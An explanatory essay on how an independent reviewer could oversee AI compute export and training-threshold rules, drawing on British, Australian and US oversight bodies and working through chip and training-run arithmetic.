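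The reviewer should find out whether anyone used the information that reporting rules collect. The EU receives notices of large training runs, California receives incident reports, and BIS will receive reports from suppliers who ship chips to American-owned companies in the five countries where it fears diversion. The reviewer could take 50 such reports and check whether an official read each one, compared it with anything else, or asked the company a question about it. The reviewer could also check whether another agency got a copy and what it did with it. Requiring a report may do some good even if nobody reads it, because a company has to notice an incident before it can report it. But if officials had acted on none of the 50, the government would have to explain why it still required them.

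The cost of the November rule is hard to measure. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary by AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the research firm of that name has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. The total mixes the rule's successes with its costs. A cancelled contract to train a Chinese military model is a success, while a contract that a Malaysian hospital group signs three months late is a modest cost, and a loan that a bank refuses because nobody there understands the rule may be the worst of the three. The reviewer would have to separate these cases, then add to the costs what operators spend on lawyers and customer checks and what BIS spends on licensing.

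The remaining question is whether a narrower rule would have worked as well. A compute reviewer can test this more easily than a terrorism reviewer because cloud providers meter their customers, so the reviewer can apply a different rule to last year's records. Suppose 50 Chinese-owned customers rented more than 12,000,000 TPP, and intelligence agencies linked four of them to weapons work. Perhaps 18 of the 50 would have exceeded a limit of 24,000,000, including all four. The higher limit would then have spared 32 customers without missing any known to be linked to weapons work. That is good evidence for the higher limit but not conclusive, because the agencies may have overlooked a fifth customer, and the four might have rented less under a different limit.

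### From chips to training runs

A legislator who reads that the BIS limit is 12,000,000 TPP and the EU threshold is 10^25 operations will want to know which is stricter, and a reviewer can work out a partial answer.

The version of the H100 that Nvidia sells for large servers performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of these chips to reach the limit of 12,000,000. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, but that rate depends on skipping zeros in the data and doesn't count toward TPP. A slower H100, sold as a plug-in card, has a TPP of about 12,100, so about 990 are needed to reach the limit. The newer H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the server H100, which is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security naming it in January 2026 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

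At full speed, 760 of the faster chips perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed, close to what Meta reported for the largest Llama 3.1 model. That leaves 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

3 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

This is just short of the EU threshold and about a tenth of California's. The chips would pass the EU threshold after about 55 weeks and California's after ten and a half years. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 on them would take four years.

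The reviewer could fairly conclude that a customer who stays under the limit at one data centre will not train a leading model there in any useful time. If the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies training such models on rented chips, the limit leaves a wide safety margin. A higher limit might do this with fewer licences.

The comparison with the EU threshold of 10^25 operations is less certain. At 50% of full speed, the same chips pass it within the year, but at 30% they reach only 7 × 10^24. The number format matters even more. An H100 can do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP stays the same, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, but a plain count of operations doubles. A developer who trained mostly in 8-bit could use the same chips to perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, nearly twice the EU threshold.

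The reviewer also could not conclude that the American limit is too strict, because the calculation covers only training, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict the computing power used for "training or running" advanced models. Running a model of Llama 3.1's size takes about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. Even at a tenth of full speed, 760 H100s could produce about 90,000 tokens a second, enough for about 3,000 AI agents writing 30 tokens a second each. An operator that had trained no models could still pose a serious threat by using those agents to look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems.

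TPP is also a poor measure of this second use. How fast a chip runs a model often depends on how fast it can read its memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but reads memory over 40% faster, so 760 H200s would usually run a model faster than 760 H100s. BIS's January rule on chip sales limits memory speed as well as TPP. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the limit for remote access uses TPP alone.

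The BIS limit applies to the capacity of a customer's chips, however long they are used, while the EU threshold applies to the total operations used in training. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the BIS limit 13 times over but performs only about 3.4 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the EU threshold. A customer who rents 700 for three years never reaches the BIS limit but can perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold.

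An official can count chips before anyone uses them, and an operator can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. But people can use the same chips to design a drug or a weapon, so a rule about chips will catch a lot of harmless work. A rule about training runs is closer to what lawmakers fear, but officials depend on the developer's own records, and once a run has finished, people can copy the model and switching off the chips won't undo that. A reviewer who recommended bringing 12,000,000 TPP "into line" with 10^25 operations would be treating a rule about chips and a rule about training runs as the same kind of rule.

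### Whether to judge the goal

Lord Shackleton had to take the need for terrorism legislation as given. Rowe thought that the reviewer of the 2000 act should consider this need, and the Australian Monitor's act lets it ask whether a law "remains necessary" without a minister's permission. Reviewing the need for a law stops short of judging its goal. Viscount Colville, for example, wanted to end the power to exclude people from part of the country, but he did not thereby question the goal of preventing terrorism.

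People disagree about the goal of compute rules. Many who want AI to be safe do not think the United States should try to hold back Chinese companies, and many of those who want to hold them back care little about safety thresholds.

One argument for letting the reviewer judge a rule's goal is that the evidence behind it may be secret. If the case for limiting Chinese access to chips rests on intelligence about military use, only someone who can see that intelligence can judge whether it is reliable. The goals of different rules can also conflict. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as the H200, and in November it restricted remote access to chips in other countries. Both decisions may follow from a consistent policy, but a reviewer who had to take each rule's purpose as given might never find out whether they do.

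Readers might also take approval of the details as approval of the whole policy. If a compute reviewer found that BIS was running its licensing system well, ministers could quote the finding to defend a policy the reviewer had never been allowed to consider.

The case against having the reviewer judge the policy's goals is that access to secrets helps a reviewer establish facts, but not decide what a country should want. Whether slowing down Chinese AI is worth a worse relationship with China is a political judgement, and voters can remove a president who gets it wrong. Anderson made a similar point when he attributed the loosening of British terrorism law between 2010 and 2012 mainly to the manifestos of the two governing parties and their appeal to voters, rather than to criticism from reviewers. Officials would also share less with a reviewer who campaigned against the government's China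 policy, and companies and opposition politicians would start using the reports to attack that policy.

The second argument is stronger, but it applies only to the goal itself. The reviewer should be free to examine everything else, including whether the facts behind the goal are true, whether two rules work against each other, and whether the country still needs a particular rule to achieve the goal. If a rule is no longer needed, the reviewer should be able to recommend repealing it. For this to work, the government has to state the goal. The BIS rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, and a limit that makes sense for one of these may not make sense for another. The reviewer could begin by asking officials which of them the figure of 12,000,000 was meant to address, and should note in the report if they can't say.

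### Who sets the agenda

In Australia, under the 2021 text, the Prime Minister or Attorney-General can refer a matter to the Monitor, who must then report on it. The minister who made the reference can change its terms, and the Prime Minister can decide the order in which the Monitor deals with references. A parliamentary committee can also refer matters, but the Monitor may decline them. Parliament can also require a review by law, as it did for TOLA. The Monitor can also start reviews on its own initiative.

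References have advantages. A minister who has asked a question is more likely to read the answer, and the committee's request about TOLA concerned a law that plainly needed attention. But references can crowd out the office's other work. Roger Gyles, who became Australia's Monitor in late 2014, produced detailed reports on matters that the government had referred to him. His two annual reports, of 11 and 24 pages, described the terrorist threat, listed changes in the law and set out future work, but Blackbourn found that they did not evaluate the laws. Gyles was short of staff for part of this time, so references were not the only cause, but the work he dropped was work that no minister had requested.

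For compute rules, much of the most useful work would be reviews that no minister has requested. A minister is unlikely to ask whether another department has been using cloud customers' records for immigration cases, or whether any analysis supports a limit that the National Security Council chose. The reviewer therefore needs a legal right to start reviews, but that right is of little use if ministers can fill the reviewer's year with other tasks. A statute could let the reviewer postpone a minister's request that would displace work already under way, as long as it published the reason.

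A reviewer with complete freedom to choose questions might follow the headlines, or keep returning to one company that had been rude to them, while a dull but important reporting duty went unexamined for years. Britain guards against this by requiring its reviewer to report every year on the main terrorism act. The Australian act requires the Monitor to give particular emphasis to provisions that officials have used or considered in the current or previous financial year. That approach would suit compute rules if it made an exception for reporting duties that officials have never enforced. Those duties would otherwise get the least attention, and the legislature may need to know why officials never enforced them.

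## Technical expertise: one reviewer, advisers or a panel

If officials have never enforced a reporting duty, the reason may be that nobody in the agency could understand the reports. A reviewer can discover this only if they understand the reports themselves, which takes some knowledge of how to measure chips, how developers count and divide training runs, how cloud companies bill and log their customers, and how export-control law works. Few people know two of these subjects well, and hardly anyone knows all four.

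### Reading the records

A patient lawyer could learn to convert a manufacturer's published chip speeds into TPP, but cloud records are harder to interpret. Providers often bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a Chinese-owned customer's invoices for one year add up to 5 million hours on server H100s. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 570 chips, or 9 million TPP, well under the BIS limit of 12 million. But a customer who rented 1,140 chips for six months and none for the other six would have the same total, with 18 million TPP available during the rental. To tell these customers apart, a reviewer would have to know to ask for the provider's hourly usage logs, and know whether the logs include chips that a customer reserved but left idle.

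Training logs need the same care. Suppose a law counts each training run separately against a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a developer reports two runs, of 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. If the second run started from the parameters that the first produced, the developer has really done one run of 1.1 × 10^25. A barrister would probably not know that the training log existed, but an engineer who has trained models could check it in a minute by looking at the model's error at the start of the second run. A language model that starts from random parameters can only guess, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, its error on the usual scale begins near 11.8, the natural logarithm of 128,000. A model that has already had most of its training might begin at about 2.

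Engineers would have to learn the law. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist, chairs a panel of technologists that advises Britain's surveillance overseers. In *Watching the watchers*, a 2025 Computer Weekly interview, she recalled being handed the surveillance statute, a "big book", and finding it "an awful lot to learn". An engineer new to export control would need to understand when a company has "knowledge" of a customer's plans, and why a 2009 agency opinion still matters.

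Barristers master unfamiliar technical subjects, often very quickly, but in court they have an expert on their own side and another on the opposing side who will point out their mistakes. A compute reviewer would hear mainly from engineers at the agency and the companies, all of whom have an interest in the outcome.

A part-time reviewer also has little time to learn. David Anderson spent one day a week at the Home Office, about 50 days a year, and struggled to cover even his own field. In *Shades of Independent Review*, Anderson (2017) admitted that one-off reports had crowded out other work. Nearly three years had passed since the last report on restrictions on terrorism suspects and on asset freezes, and no reviewer had yet reported on two powers that Parliament created in 2015.

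### Advisers to a single reviewer

The cheapest remedy is to give the reviewer some help. Anderson started with a junior official and Clive Walker, the law professor who sent him reading lists and answered his questions for six years without asking for payment.

In 2014 the government planned to replace the reviewer with a board, as Walker had long wanted. Parliament instead passed a law for a board that would work under the reviewer's direction, and the Home Secretary, Theresa May, chose not to bring it into force. After the 2015 election she offered Anderson an extra £50,000, which he spent on advisers. He promoted Walker and added two barristers, Alyson Kilpatrick and Hashi Mohamed. They received security clearance in 2016, in time to help with the last two reports he prepared in office.

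The advisers' posts depended on this budget, and they had no powers of their own. But Walker wrote what Anderson called the "more substantial and learned part" of the report on deporting suspects to countries that promise not to mistreat them, and Anderson credited him as co-author. All three advisers were lawyers, so they added more of the expertise the office already had. That may have been right for terrorism law, but for compute the statute would need to require that some of the reviewer's staff be engineers, because a lawyer choosing colleagues may well choose other lawyers.

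A single departure can also delay the work of a very small staff. When Roger Gyles was Australia's Monitor, his only adviser left partway through his first inquiry, and Blackbourn found that this delayed the report for months. By February 2016 the office had the equivalent of four full-time staff. A compute reviewer with one engineer would risk the same delay, and a replacement might wait months for clearance.

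The reviewer can also overrule an adviser without telling anyone, a weakness that is harder to fix with money. If the engineer thinks the 12,000,000 TPP limit is badly designed and the reviewer thinks it is adequate, readers see only the reviewer's opinion.

### The British technology panel

Britain has used a standing panel in surveillance oversight. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, runs an office (IPCO) that inspects how police and intelligence agencies use surveillance powers. Its judges also approve warrants. The Independent Surveillance Review, which the think tank RUSI convened, had heard that earlier commissioners needed help from people with the right skills, perhaps legal and technical "juniors".

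In 2016 Anderson recommended a small panel of outside experts for the new Commissioner. He accepted that the office would need its own technical staff but doubted that it could easily hire people who were at the forefront of their fields and also understood the agencies' secret systems. Parliament agreed, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Commissioner to maintain a Technology Advisory Panel. The act's chapter on *Oversight arrangements* lets the Commissioner appoint as many members as the work needs.

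IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has never been large. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, its five members worked an average of 25 days each that year and shared a half-time secretary. Together, that is roughly one full-time job. The panel had six members in 2024, and IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page now lists five. Their contracts are for 20 days a year, though Calder told Computer Weekly that she works more.

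The panel can legally require the organisations it helps to oversee to disclose documents and information, but it has never used this power. Calder prefers to rely on trust. The panel's advice cannot bind the Commissioner, who also decides whether to publish it. According to the 2019 report, the panel's remit excludes law, party politics and moral philosophy.

The best-documented example of its influence is from 2019, after MI5, the domestic security service, had held surveillance data unlawfully. Inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 that year, and a panel member helped them interview the engineers about how its computer systems handled the data. In its report to IPCO, the panel called this support "crucial". The panel was assessing its own work, but the claim is easy to believe. Calder explained that an inspector may know what they want to find out without knowing the technology, so a panel member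 can help them phrase the question or understand the answer. A compute reviewer would need similar help at a data centre. In 2024, panel members joined inspections of all three main intelligence agencies and several police bodies, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*.

But a panel that advises only when asked may not be consulted on important decisions. In January 2025 the Commissioner reportedly approved a secret order against Apple, which responded by ceasing to offer British users its strongest encryption service for stored data. Computer Weekly understood that he had not consulted the panel first. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed, and Calder said that the panel rarely gets involved in specific details. A compute panel should therefore be able to give unrequested advice, and the reviewer should have to publish as much of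 it as secrecy allows.

Technical experts also cannot settle every question. The British panel once hoped to measure scientifically how intrusive different kinds of surveillance are, and held a conference on the idea. Calder now doubts that this will ever be possible, because too much depends on context. Similarly, experts on compute could calculate how many customers a higher limit would release from licensing, but not how much added risk that relief would justify.

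### Technologists who vote

The United States has gone further and put a technologist on the reviewing body itself, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board is an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. Its statute provides for five members who serve staggered six-year terms, and only the chair works full-time. The board can see federal agencies' records, including classified ones, and can ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government.

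Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, joined the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2018 and served until President Trump dismissed him in January 2025. As a member, he could vote on findings and publish a separate opinion, which an adviser usually cannot do. In February 2020 the board reported that a National Security Agency programme for collecting phone records had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Congress let the legal authority for the programme lapse the next month, though the agency had already stopped using it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the report was Felten's work.

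The statute for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lists expertise in privacy and civil liberties as a qualification for members, but it does not reserve a seat for a technologist. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, was on the board because a president nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. To guarantee a compute engineer among the reviewers, a law would have to require one.

### Experts who work for the regulator

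Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A March 2025 regulation allows the panel up to 60 members. They advise on testing methods and on which models pose systemic risk. They can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for stricter regulation. The Commission can respond to an alert by investigating the model or by designating it for stricter regulation, even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

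This power is stronger than the British panel's because the experts can start a process themselves. Its effect is harder to judge because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

A European compute reviewer should not use these experts for most of its work, even though they already know the rules and the models. If the panel had advised the Commission that a model was harmless, and the Commission had relied on that advice, a reviewer who used the same experts to examine the decision would be asking them to assess themselves. The reviewer should read every alert and check what the Commission did with it, but it needs other people to judge whether the panel was right.

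### How an Australian lawyer reviewed a technical law

Australia's 2020 review of TOLA, the law that lets agencies demand technical help from communications companies, is probably the closest test so far of how a lawyer handles such a technical subject. James Renwick, a barrister who was then the Monitor, led the review. At a public hearing that February, he heard evidence from the Law Council of Australia, the software industry, the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs (INSLM, 2020). He had also travelled to London, where he spent time with the British technology panel and asked how changing technology affects oversight.

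One of the hardest questions was what counts as a "systemic weakness". The law forbids agencies from making a company build one into its products, but engineers and officials can disagree about, for example, whether a change that opens one suspect's phone makes everybody else's less secure.

INSLM's *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access)* found the law largely necessary, but proportionate only if parliament changed who could issue compulsory orders. Renwick wanted to move that power from agency heads and the Attorney-General to a tribunal that could rule independently on technical questions. He also proposed a new Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a retired judge with access to technical advice, who would help approve the orders, monitor the system and issue guidelines. He thought this would cost very little. Voluntary requests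 for help would have stayed much as they were, apart from a standard form.

Renwick handled the technical questions partly by designing a body that could answer them in later cases. This was sensible for TOLA, where the answers depend on the particular product and order. It would work less well for a rule that sets a single numerical limit. A compute reviewer who recommended that someone with technical advice consider whether 12,000,000 TPP is the right limit would be passing the legislature's question to someone else.

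The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (2020) published the report on 10 July 2020, ten days after Renwick's term had ended. The Attorney-General said the government would not respond until the committee had finished its own review, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. Australia does not appear to have created the new commissioner. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2022), which examines how law enforcement agencies have used the powers, first received money for this work in the 2020–21 budget. This oversight is useful, but it takes place after agencies have used the powers, whereas Renwick wanted an independent decision before a company had to comply.

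### Experts with a stake in the answer

Most people who have trained a frontier model work or have worked for a company that the rules cover. Many academics who study such models depend on those companies for grants or free computing time. The people with the fewest ties to these companies tend to have the least experience of very large training runs.

The reviewer's main technical expert should probably work full-time. Anderson defended part-time work for reviewers because an independent income from practising as barristers would protect them from government pressure. A barrister's clients can be varied, and Anderson acted for an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden until his appointment. An AI engineer with a 20-day contract would also need another income, but it would most likely come from an AI developer, a chip maker or a cloud company, which would create a conflict of interest.

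Frontier developers can pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year, and often much more, so a budget like Anderson's £50,000 would not employ one for long. Someone who has managed a large cluster, audited cloud bills or run training jobs at a national laboratory could do most of the reviewer's work without being a top model designer, and some of these people would accept less money for a few years in an interesting public job. The legislature would still have to pay them well above an ordinary official's salary.

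A two-year cooling-off period before appointment would keep out people who had just left a regulated company. After two years, a candidate would still understand the arithmetic of chips and training runs, which changes slowly, but might not know the latest ways of hiding a large rental, which may change within months. A shorter period, with a longer ban on judging the former employer, would lose less expertise, but it would not deal with shares. A former employee may hold shares in a private company that they cannot sell, and a blind trust is little help when the owner knows what is in it. The reviewer should turn down a candidate who cannot sell a large holding.

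An engineer who hopes to join a cloud company after leaving the job has a reason to treat that company leniently while reviewing it. A ban on moving to any regulated company would put off many good candidates, so the law might instead require a one-year gap before such a move, with the engineer paid from public funds.

Secondments are cheaper. A cloud company could lend the reviewer an engineer for six months. The engineer would have current knowledge, but would be examining their own employer or its competitors. They could teach the reviewer's staff how billing systems work, but should not help write findings. Secondees from universities or government laboratories would be safer, provided the laboratory had not helped draft the rule.

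Disclosure works better when the interests are small. The British panel publishes its members' interests in IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel’s Register of Interests* (2025), where Daryl Burns declared advisory roles at a quantum technology company and a biometrics company, commercial ties that readers should know about. But the register lists current interests, so Karen Danesi's entry shows only a post at the UK Cyber Security Council. Computer Weekly reported that she worked for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its cyber-security arm until 2023.

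The Industrial Strategy Advisory Council (2026), which advises British ministers, asks its members to update their declarations of interests at each meeting and to withdraw where necessary. One member, Clare Barclay, is a serving Microsoft president. That may be acceptable for general advice on industry, but a Microsoft executive on a compute panel could advise on little, because they would have to withdraw from discussions of customer checks, cloud thresholds and most of Microsoft's rivals.

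Ties to the government can be as awkward as ties to companies. Anderson said that members of the British panel should not work for the government or the agencies, or have contracts with the agencies, although past connections could be useful. In 2025 half the members were academics and half had backgrounds in defence or intelligence. People can join only at the panel's invitation and must pass the most intrusive level of vetting. Critics say the panel is too close to the agencies, which Calder denies.

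Vetting can also exclude people with the opposite leanings. IPCO tried to appoint Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law who had worked with privacy groups, as its head of investigations. MI5 objected and the Home Office refused him clearance. A court later found the refusal unfair, but by then IPCO had given up on the appointment. A compute reviewer should advertise its technical posts and publish the qualifications it wants, so that outsiders can at least see who had a chance to apply.

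### Three members instead of one

In 2008 two Australian senators, Judith Troeth and Gary Humphries, introduced a bill for a single reviewer of terrorism laws. The Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs (2008) recommended a panel of three instead. The committee found that a single reviewer is simpler and may be cheaper (Parliament of Australia, 2008). But witnesses warned that people might come to doubt the independence of someone who stayed for years, or see a lone reviewer as an advocate for the laws. Three members could bring different expertise, and their terms could be staggered so that they did not all leave together. Parliament nevertheless created a single Monitor two years later.

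Staggered terms have another advantage for compute, which the committee had no reason to consider. If each member serves three years and one is replaced every year, the panel will always have someone who joined within the past year and has fairly recent knowledge of the technology. But in practice, offices often reappoint existing members. Calder joined the British panel in 2018, became its chair in 2022 and began another two-year term in January 2026 (IPCO, 2026). Reappointment gives the panel continuity, and probably also reflects how few people have the expertise, clearance and time.

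Anderson objected to a panel because he thought it would divide the work, struggle to build close relationships with officials and put off strong candidates. A panel might also find it hard to take a clear position at short notice when a committee or a journalist calls, and it might produce bland compromises. The American board shows that a panel can avoid such compromises. In 2023 it split three to two over whether a court should have to approve searches for Americans' communications in a foreign surveillance database, and it published both opinions. The other problems are serious, but a chair who can speak for the panel would reduce them.

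The choice between these designs should depend on how much of the verdict is technical. A single reviewer with two engineers on staff might be enough for California's current law, which relies mainly on disclosure. Verdicts under the BIS rule depend on a hardware limit, usage records and a definition of linked data centres. A three-member panel seems better for that rule, made up of a lawyer, an engineer who has run large clusters or training jobs, and someone who knows how companies evade export controls. The engineer should have a vote and the right to publish a dissent. The law should also name a substitute engineer, in case a conflict of interest forces the first to withdraw and leaves the panel judging a technical limit without technical knowledge.

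## Access to state secrets and company data

An engineer with a vote still needs access to the records. Suppose the engineer wants to know why BIS refused a licence to a data centre in Singapore that hoped to rent chips to a Chinese-owned drug company. The file contains an intelligence report linking the customer to a military laboratory, and a spreadsheet showing what each of the data centre's fifty largest customers rents and pays. Both documents are secret, but a security clearance gives the engineer a route only to the intelligence report.

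The intelligence report is classified, and the US government decides who may read it. A reviewer with clearance and a reason to see the report can therefore read it, unless the information came from another state. Getting clearance can be slow. Australia appointed Roger Gyles as acting Monitor in late 2014, pending security vetting, and Blackbourn records that his formal appointment came in August 2015.

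The spreadsheet that the data centre gave BIS for a licence decision is the data centre's proprietary data. A security clearance gives nobody a right to see it, because clearance covers only the government's own secrets. US export law also limits what officials may do with information from licence applications, and the EU's AI Act obliges the Commission to protect the trade secrets it receives. A law creating a reviewer would therefore have to state that the reviewer is entitled to see company data in the regulator's files. Otherwise an agency lawyer could, in good faith, hand over the intelligence report and withhold the spreadsheet.

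Leaks of state secrets and company data would do different kinds of harm. A leaked intelligence report can put a source in danger decades later. A leaked customer list mainly helps competitors and is out of date within a year or two. A training method might be very valuable for six months, until someone else works it out.

### Trust or legal powers

In February 2017 Blackbourn found that the British reviewer had no statutory powers of access, although David Anderson had reported "few practical difficulties" in getting classified information or reaching the people who worked with it. Anderson still recommended in 2013 that the government consider putting such powers into statute, citing Australia's. It had not done so by the time he left the post.

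Australia's Monitor can summon people to a hearing, question them under oath and send anyone a notice demanding documents. Someone who fails to produce them can go to prison for up to six months. The Monitor's act, in the 2021 text on the Federal Register of Legislation, also removes criminal and civil liability under secrecy provisions, which witnesses might otherwise have to break to comply with the Monitor.

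Trust works in the UK largely because the Home Office holds the files. It deals with the reviewer every week and benefits when a respected outsider tells Parliament that a power is sound. A minister can order a reluctant official to cooperate, and the reviewer can embarrass the department in public, as Anderson did in 2011 over secret evidence in civil courts.

A cloud company has none of these reasons to cooperate. It may meet the reviewer only once, and it gains little from praise in a report that few of its customers will read. Ministers cannot give its staff orders. Even a company that wants to help may be unable to, because its contracts promise customers confidentiality and a customer could sue over a voluntary disclosure. Such contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires, so a formal demand protects the company. Many company lawyers would probably ask for one before handing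 anything over.

The Australian model therefore suits companies better, but a company that answers under threat tends to answer the question exactly as worded. If the reviewer demands "usage records", the company may send four million rows with column names that nobody outside it understands. Someone at the company has to explain them, and a law cannot easily compel a helpful explanation. The reviewer should ask first and use the notice only if that fails, as the British technology panel does.

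The threat of prison is also poorly suited to a corporation, because it would fall on whoever received the notice, perhaps a compliance manager who had no part in the decision to refuse. A daily fine, set as a share of the company's revenue from renting compute, would put pressure on the people who made that decision. Prison would still be useful against a witness who lies under oath or destroys records.

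Legal powers also matter inside government when the reviewer needs files held outside the department they usually deal with, such as any National Security Council papers on the BIS limit. A statute could entitle the reviewer to papers from every office that helped to write a rule. A president could still claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice, and the courts might take years to settle the dispute. In practice, the reviewer could do what Anderson did and tell the legislature that nobody would show them the reasons.

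### What a cloud provider can see

Even with legal powers, a reviewer can't obtain records that don't exist, so it has to know what cloud providers can observe. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) concluded that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. This is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and to tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. The provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

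A provider knows the name on the contract and who pays the bill. Under the BIS rule it should also find out who the ultimate parent company is, though a reseller can hide this. It knows which chips the customer used, where they were, how many hours they were used, and how heavily. It can measure how much data moved between the servers and how much entered or left the building, without reading the data.

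Patterns in these measurements can reveal how a customer is using the chips. The customer is probably training a model if 8,000 chips run at a steady rate day and night for 40 days, exchanging huge amounts of data with each other and almost none with the outside world. The customer is probably running a finished model for the public if the load rises every morning, falls at night and comes with millions of small outside connections.

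The reviewer's findings can depend on which records it requests. If those 8,000 chips are server H100s working at 40% of full speed, they perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in the 40 days, just over the EU threshold. At 35% they perform about 9.6 × 10^24, just under it. An invoice shows the number of chips and days but not the percentage, so a reviewer who asked only for invoices could not tell whether the customer had crossed the threshold, though the provider's hardware logs might show it.

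A cloud provider's invoices and logs would not show whether a customer's model designs medicines or writes malware. A provider that controls the machines might sometimes be able to inspect what a customer is running, but contracts and encryption normally prevent this, and a provider that did it would lose customers.

Since 2024 it has also become harder to tell training from ordinary use. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Many of the chips in such a run mostly generate text, so from outside the run can look like a service for the public, except that hardly anyone is connecting to it.

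Heim and colleagues suggested that "confidential computing" might eventually help. A chip using this technique protects the customer's code and data even while processing them, and can issue a signed statement about the software it is running. A customer could use such a statement to prove one fact, perhaps that it had run a required test, without revealing anything else. This would take further research. The disadvantage for the reviewer is that a provider offering confidential computing sees even less of what its customers do, unless they agree to prove something.

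Some of the largest developers run their own data centres, without a separate provider. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover these companies too, so that developers could not avoid them by supplying their own compute. A reviewer would normally check the training log against the chip meter, but here both come from the same company. Electricity bills and chip deliveries are cruder evidence, but outside parties also keep records of them.

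### Which records would test a regulator's claims

The reviewer's job is to judge the rule, so it should demand only records that could disprove a regulator's claims. Four claims a regulator might make need quite different evidence.

| The regulator's claim | Evidence in government files | Evidence that companies hold |
|---|---|---|
| The limit stops large rentals to the wrong customers | Licence applications, decisions and reasons; intelligence on the customers | Hourly usage logs for customers just under the limit; names of customers turned away |
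| A higher limit would be unsafe | The analysis behind the number | Last year's rentals, by size and parent company |
| Developers report every large training run | Reports received and any follow-up questions | Lists of training jobs; the cloud provider's hardware logs |
| Officials use the data only for its stated purpose | A log of who opened each report and who received a copy | Usually nothing |

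The reviewer usually needs only a sample of customer logs, which might cover thirty customers just under the reporting limit, from three providers, rather than all several thousand. Providers could also replace customers' names with codes before handing over the logs. But if each provider used its own codes, a customer that split a rental among the three would look like three separate customers, and the reviewer would miss the split. To prevent this, the providers would have to generate the codes from the parent company's registration number using the same secret formula, so that each parent had one code. Even this fails if the customer has hidden its parent, so the reviewer would sometimes need the names.

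### Huawei's source code

Companies have sometimes shown outsiders far more sensitive material than usage logs. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the source code of products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearance. From 2014 a board led by a senior GCHQ official oversaw their work.

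In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had given assurance that the risks from Huawei's role in critical networks were "sufficiently mitigated". But for 2017–18, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board offered "only limited assurance".

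The March 2019 report was harsher, identifying "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, though the board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to the law firm Skadden (2019). In 2020 the board again gave only limited assurance. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the accountants Ernst & Young examined whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern. Huawei had made limited progress on the previous year's problems, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

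A centre that Huawei owned and paid for thus produced findings that badly damaged Huawei. The staff's clearance, the outside board and the regular audits may all have helped. Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to keep selling in Britain and its customers could buy from someone else. A cloud company that already has its customers would risk much less by refusing to let a reviewer in, which is another reason to give the reviewer legal powers.

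The centre also had trouble confirming that the code its engineers read was the code running in British networks. To check, engineers rebuild a product from its source code and compare the result with what the operators have installed, but Huawei's way of building software made this difficult. A compute reviewer would have a similar problem with training logs. A log is good evidence only if something else, such as a cloud provider's meter, connects it to the chips that did the work.

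In July 2020 the British government told operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ten years of source code review had informed its view of Huawei, but the immediate reason for the decision was a new American export restriction. The restriction cut Huawei off from chips it relied on, which left British officials unsure that they could vouch for the company's future products.

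### Evaluators inside Anthropic

AI developers have recently begun to open their own records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

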